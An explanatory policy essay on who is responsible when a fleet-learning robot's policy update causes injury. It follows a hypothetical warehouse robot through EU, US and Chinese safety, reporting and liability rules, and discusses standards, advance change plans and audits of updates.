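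Such records can also show whether a repair has failed or has not yet reached the vehicle. Waymo needed to finish the rollout if the cars that passed school buses in Austin in November 2025 still had the old software, but it needed a different repair if they already had the correction.

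## Who is responsible for a robot that changes after it is sold

Safety approval for machines usually covers a fixed product. The maker shows that a design meets the rules, and every copy it sells should match that design. But a robot in a learning fleet that was bought in March may run a different policy by April, while the evidence behind its approval still describes the March version.

Suppose a European warehouse takes delivery of 20 picking robots in March 2027. Each has a wheeled base and one arm that lifts plastic totes off shelves. A scanner at the front stops the robot when someone is in its way. The maker has 1,000 of these robots in 40 warehouses, and in October 2027 it sends them all a new policy, trained mostly on recordings from other customers, who keep people out of the aisles. The policy has learned to swing the arm sideways across the aisle, which saves two seconds per tote.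 In this warehouse, people walk in the aisles and the scanner doesn't cover the side where the arm swings, so the arm hits a worker and breaks their wrist.

Someone has to report the injury, someone has to stop the other robots from causing similar injuries, and someone has to pay. European law covers these duties in the most detail, although several of its rules are new or not yet in force.

### When an update makes a new machine

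The picking robot falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the maker has to assess its risks, meet a list of safety requirements and declare that it has done so. A "substantial modification" restarts this process. A change counts as one only if it meets all of these conditions:

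- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The October update was digital, came after the sale and created a new hazard. If the maker can make the aisle safe only by adding a side scanner and connecting it to the safety controller, the update also meets the last condition. If a lower speed limit in the existing settings is enough, the update doesn't meet that condition and is not a substantial modification, even though it led to a broken wrist.

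The condition about planning is harder to apply, because the definition doesn't specify how precisely a maker has to describe a change in advance. The maker can argue that it planned the update, since it told every customer to expect a new policy each month, but nobody planned the sideways swing. If announcing "monthly policy updates" were enough, a maker's own updates would hardly ever meet the definition. The rules on risk assessment suggest a stricter reading, because the maker has to consider hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. It can't do that for an update whose contents it hasn't specified.

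Anyone who substantially modifies a robot takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the warehouse had hired an integrator to retrain the policy without the maker's involvement, the integrator could have become legally responsible for the robot. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if their changes might affect compliance. People who modify a robot at home for their own use are exempt.

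Machines that go on the market up to 19 January 2027 stay under the old Machinery Directive. TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that there is no transition period in which both the directive and the new regulation apply. A fleet can therefore contain identical robots that run the same policy but fall under different laws.

### Who checks a learned policy

Makers assess most machines themselves. Under the Machinery Regulation, however, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function, such as a network that detects people and stops the robot's arm. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, noted this requirement in draft minutes from April. Makers can assess a conventional person detector themselves if they fully apply suitable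 official standards.

The picking robot's policy probably doesn't ensure a safety function, since it moves totes and the scanner protects people. The maker could therefore do its own assessment of the robot, and no outsider would have to see the October update. This is reasonable as long as the safety functions protect people whatever the policy does. Here they didn't, because the maker had designed them around the old policy's movements.

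Even for a learned safety function, the rule is unclear because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also the far more common ones whose parameters change only during training. Fleet learning falls between the two, since each robot's copy of the policy is fixed until the next update but the fleet as a whole keeps learning. If the term covers only systems that learn after deployment, a maker could argue that its robots never evolve by themselves and so avoid the outside assessment, even if it replaces their person detector every month.

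Official guidance could settle this question, but it is late. The editorial group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions by October 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by the machinery-safety software company IBF Solutions. The official guidance won't be legally binding.

Systems that do count as self-evolving must meet extra requirements. They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". If the maker had defined the space beside the robot as off limits, the sideways swing would have broken this rule. It must also be possible to correct the systems at all times. Another requirement prohibits dangerous changes that the machine or its operators make to settings or rules, including while the machine learns. It doesn't mention changes that the manufacturer sends, which is how a fleet usually learns.

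### Where the AI Act's rules went

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider specified and documented it at the first one. The provider must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. After the sale, it must monitor the system under a written plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

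These rules won't apply directly to the picking robot. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. It requires the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Digital Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect, including the rules on feedback loops, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list omits Article 43, which contains the rule on changes fixed in advance. The Commission's new power covers only the annex of safety requirements, so the Commission apparently can't add such a rule to the definition of substantial modification. Makers of learning machines would then have to rely on the vaguer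 words "foreseen or planned". The list also omits the AI Act's duties for companies that use a system, such as informing workers about it and suspending its use when it seems dangerous, though general workplace safety law imposes some similar duties.

Two trade unionists, Ståhl and Romani, object to the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They say machinery is now in a two-year limbo. Makers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the two argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says instead that the aim is to reorganise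 the duties, not remove them, and that the existing safety requirements still apply in full. It adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

The two-year wait would have applied to the picking robot even if machinery had not been moved, because the same law postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. But the move made it less certain that duties will apply from that date. The AI Act's duties would have started automatically, whereas the new ones depend on the Commission finishing them, and Parliament or the Council can still object.

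| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited security flaws and severe security incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products that go on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements due in the Machinery Regulation; AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other products |

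The injury in October 2027 would fall under the Machinery Regulation and the new liability rules, but it would happen ten months before the AI requirements are due to take effect.

### Reporting the injury and stopping the robots

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a maker that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine endangers people, the maker must also immediately inform the authorities in every EU country where it sold the machine. The regulation sets no deadline in days for informing them. An injury alone doesn't trigger the duty to inform, since the maker might decide that the robot complied and that the warehouse should have kept people out of the aisle.

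Under national law, the employer usually has to report a serious accident as well, but to the labour authority or the accident insurer. The employer may not know that a new policy arrived two days before the broken wrist, and the maker, which knows about the policy, may not hear about the injury. Unless someone connects the two, the other 39 warehouses get no warning.

The robot's records should help. The regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of changes to its software. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article, notes that this includes authorised changes. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. If the picking policy counts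 as neither safety software nor self-evolving, investigators could prove that the software was updated but might find no record of why the arm moved as it did.

Authorities can also demand source code if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. Neither a policy's millions or billions of parameters nor its training recordings fit that definition. An authority could still ask for them under a broader duty to supply any information needed to demonstrate compliance, but a maker might dispute that.

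The Cyber Resilience Act sets stricter deadlines. When a maker learns that someone is exploiting a security flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These deadlines could apply if an attacker had poisoned the recordings to produce the sideways swing, but they don't apply to a training mistake, even if it causes the same injury.

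The maker can stop the fleet fastest, because it can restore the old policy remotely. The regulation would treat that as a corrective action rather than a recall, which it defines as getting the product back. National authorities can order a maker to act if it refuses, and they must alert other EU countries when the danger crosses borders. The warehouse can switch off its own 20 robots but has no control over the other 980.

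The Machinery Regulation may not cover home robots, because it excludes household appliances covered by other EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance. One advantage of consumer law is that an accident involving a consumer product can itself trigger a duty to report. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a maker that learns of an accident causing death or serious harm to someone's health must report it without undue delay.

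### Who pays in Europe

National accident insurance would normally cover the worker's medical costs and part of her wages. She or the insurer could then claim against the maker under product liability law, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless.

Under the EU's 1985 directive, a maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence might have worked here, because the original policy kept the arm out of the aisle. The new Product Liability Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The new directive also treats software as a product, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective.

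The worker still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which would be difficult with a neural network. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for the October policy. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the injury once she has shown that it is likely. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

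Several companies may be liable together. If the fault lay in a base model that the robot's maker bought from another company, that company could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. An integrator that substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control would be liable as a manufacturer. The customers whose recordings taught the policy to use the aisle would probably not be liable, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product and they did nothing wrong by keeping people out of their own aisles.

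The maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, though some countries may exclude this defence. The argument would be weak here because one test with a dummy in the aisle would have exposed the problem.

The directive depends on each country writing it into national law. Robots that went on the market before the directive applied generally stay under the 1985 rules, so a single fleet may fall under both sets of rules. Two workers hurt by the same update could have different chances in court because one robot was delivered in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

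### Roads, warehouses and homes in the United States

American law depends heavily on where the robot works. A carmaker must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. Because the deadline runs from that decision, a recall can come months after the repair, as one of Waymo's did. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes of cars with automated driving systems. Some states also require permits, so California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within days.

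The main federal regulator for the picking robot is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates employers, not machine makers. Employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. If doctors set the worker's wrist and sent her home, the employer would normally only record the injury in its own log. The robot's maker would not have to tell OSHA about the injury or the update.

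OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but it can fine an employer for failing to protect workers from a recognised hazard. It cannot order the maker to recall 1,000 robots or restore their old policy. An inspector who understood what had happened in one warehouse could issue warnings and persuade the maker to act, but the maker would still decide whether to stop the fleet.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers home robots. Makers, importers and sellers must report to it within 24 hours of getting information suggesting that a defect could create a substantial hazard. If a home humanoid broke its owner's wrist after an update, the case would therefore probably reach a federal regulator that can order recalls.

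| | Robotaxi | Warehouse robot | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety regulator | NHTSA | OSHA | CPSC |
| Who has to report | The company, for defects and crashes | The employer, for deaths and severe injuries | Maker, importer and seller, for hazardous defects |
| Can the regulator order a recall? | Yes | No | Yes, after a hearing |
| Safety permit before use | In some states | None specific to robots | None specific to robots |

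Reports from workplaces are also hard to use. To count robot-related deaths, Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, had to search the text of federal death records for words such as "robot". He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. Such a count can't show whether two deaths involved the same software version.

An injured American worker usually receives workers' compensation and in return can't sue the employer. She can sue the robot's maker under state law. Traditional product liability depends on whether the product was defective when it left the maker's hands, and courts have rarely had to decide how that applies to a policy that arrives seven months later. She could also argue that the maker negligently tested or released the update. The European directive is clearer about liability for later updates.

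### China's stricter rules for cars

China also regulates updates to cars much more closely than updates to humanoids. A February 2025 notice from two government bodies requires carmakers to file software updates with the authorities before releasing them, and prohibits using an update to conceal a defect. Updates that change automated driving functions need approval. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. It requires carmakers to manage and record updates, and to ensure that if an update fails, the car returns to a working software version or is left in a safe state.

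In early 2026, a government-backed committee in China published a framework for humanoid robot standards, one part of which covers safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards. China appears to have no binding rule requiring humanoid makers to file a new control policy before sending it to customers.

General law still applies in China. Under the Civil Code, a producer that discovers a defect after sale has to act promptly, for example by warning users or recalling the product, and is liable for additional harm if it doesn't. Employers report workplace accidents, but as in the United States and, for now, the EU, a report of a warehouse accident may not reach the people who know about the update.

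### What robot standards say about learning

Technical standards often fill in what laws leave open. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets more detailed requirements for safety functions, such as speed limits and protective stops, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could endanger people. It requires independent limits around the robot and a risk assessment of each installation, but it has no test for whether a learned policy is safe.

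That approach suits a changing policy as long as the installation's risk assessment covers every movement the robot can physically make. An integrator who assessed only the movements the picking robot made in March would have missed that the arm could cross the aisle. Assessing the robot's whole reach would have caught this and is clearly better for a learning fleet, although it leads to bigger safety zones and slower robots.

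The planned standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, deals mainly with falls, and there is no sign that it will set requirements for how a policy learns. This gap matters more for a humanoid than for a fixed arm because a humanoid's balance may depend on a learned policy, so an update could change how the robot falls as well as how it handles boxes.

In 2024, ISO and its sister organisation IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It describes methods and difficulties but sets no requirements that a maker could claim to meet.

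### Approving changes in advance

The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, has a possible answer to the problem of approving something that keeps changing. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts, which could look like this for the picking robot:

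| Part of the plan | What it contains | Picking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retrain the policy to handle new kinds of tote, with no change to its reach or top speed |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, and what results each version must achieve | Use recordings from every type of site, and test each version with a moving dummy in the aisle |
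| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer dropped totes, against unfamiliar movements near people |

A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The October update would have fallen outside this plan because it extended the arm's movements into the aisle, and it would also have failed the dummy test. If a maker released it anyway, investigators could compare what the maker did with what it had promised, which is much easier than arguing about whether an update was "foreseen".

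Such plans also make repairs easier. If every change needed a new approval that took several months, a maker would have a reason to leave a known fault in place. The AI Act's rule on changes specified in advance is based on the same idea, so European and American makers could prepare similar documents.

However, robots are harder to fit into such a plan than most medical AI. Doctors can check the answers of a program that looks for tumours in scans against a fixed set of cases, and the FDA can set a minimum accuracy. Retraining a robot's policy can change thousands of movements that nobody listed, and a trial large enough to rule out rare injuries may take longer than the time between updates. A narrow plan could exclude most useful learning, but a plan that permits any update meant to "improve performance" would allow almost any change.

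The United States also has no agency to approve the plan for warehouse robots. The FDA reviews many medical devices before sale, but OSHA does not do the same for these robots. In Europe, notified bodies could approve the plan, but only for machines they already have to assess.

The model would probably work best if the plan fixed the safety controller's limits on space, speed and force and allowed the robot's skills to change within them. Any change to the limits would need a new assessment, but the policy could learn to lift new totes every week. These limits resemble the Machinery Regulation's "defined task and movement space", and they are easier to check than the policy. This approach works less well for a home robot, which can hurt someone without leaving its permitted space, for example by handing a hot pan to a child.

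### Sharing reports and auditing updates

Near misses could have revealed the sideways swing before anyone was hurt. Suppose the arm comes dangerously close to someone once in 500 robot-days. A warehouse with 20 robots would see this about once every 25 days and might dismiss it, while the whole fleet would have two cases a day. The maker could spot the pattern quickly if its customers reported near misses.

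A database shared between makers would be most useful when they use the same base model, because a fault that one company finds may also be present in its competitors' robots. Aviation has a precedent in the confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, to which American pilots and others report mistakes and near misses. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty for it. An equivalent for robots could publish the type of robot, the task, the policy version and what happened, without naming the customer.

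The EU already gathers some of this information, but only every five years. Under the Machinery Regulation, member states send the Commission accident data, including serious "close calls", to help it decide which machines need stricter assessment. A fleet updated monthly would go through 60 policies between two reports.

Companies have reasonable objections to wider reporting. Reports could reveal trade secrets or help an injured person's lawyer, and a maker that reports carefully may look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Raw totals are also misleading without hours of operation, as the reports of Waymo cars passing school buses show. Keeping near-miss reports confidential and requiring companies to report robot-hours would meet some of these objections. The case for secrecy is weaker when someone has been seriously injured, and a regulator can keep commercial details confidential.

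Outside auditors could review how a maker produces updates instead of examining each policy. The Machinery Regulation already allows this for learned safety functions, under a procedure called full quality assurance. A notified body approves the maker's system for design, production and testing, then checks periodically that the maker follows it. Alternatively, the notified body can examine one version of the product, but then changes that may affect its compliance need further approval. Auditing the system is more practical for a fleet that is updated often.

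Cars provide a working example. UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and others apply, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. For each update, they must identify which cars it suits and check whether it affects anything authorities approved. The system's approval lasts up to three years. It shows that the carmaker has a sound process, but not that every update is safe.

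Machine makers have opposed some of the new European duties because of their cost and timing. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry paper from the association of machine-tool makers and others, warns that companies may interpret the new requirements differently because the requirements have to fit with other recent laws. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that an earlier version of the paper also asked for at least 24 more months before the AI provisions apply, but the later version dropped this request. The industry groups estimate that the cybersecurity rules will cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the technical design shared by a range of machines.

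The European Trade Union Confederation rejected both requests in November 2025. It argued that outside assessment is crucial when AI performs a safety function, and that companies that hadn't prepared since the rules were announced wouldn't prepare if given more time. The amendments up to July 2026 left the starting date at 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

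The cost figure comes from companies that want a delay and concerns cybersecurity, but an audit of updates could also weigh more heavily on small companies. A fixed cost of €1 million is €1,000 per robot for the maker of the picking robot and €20,000 per robot for a company with 50 machines. Regulators could reduce the burden by basing the depth of an audit on how many people a shared fault could injure. A start-up with ten slow, lightweight arms behind a fence might only have to keep version records. A company that can change the movements of 1,000 heavy robots overnight would have to let an outsider inspect its tests, training records and ability to restore the old policy.
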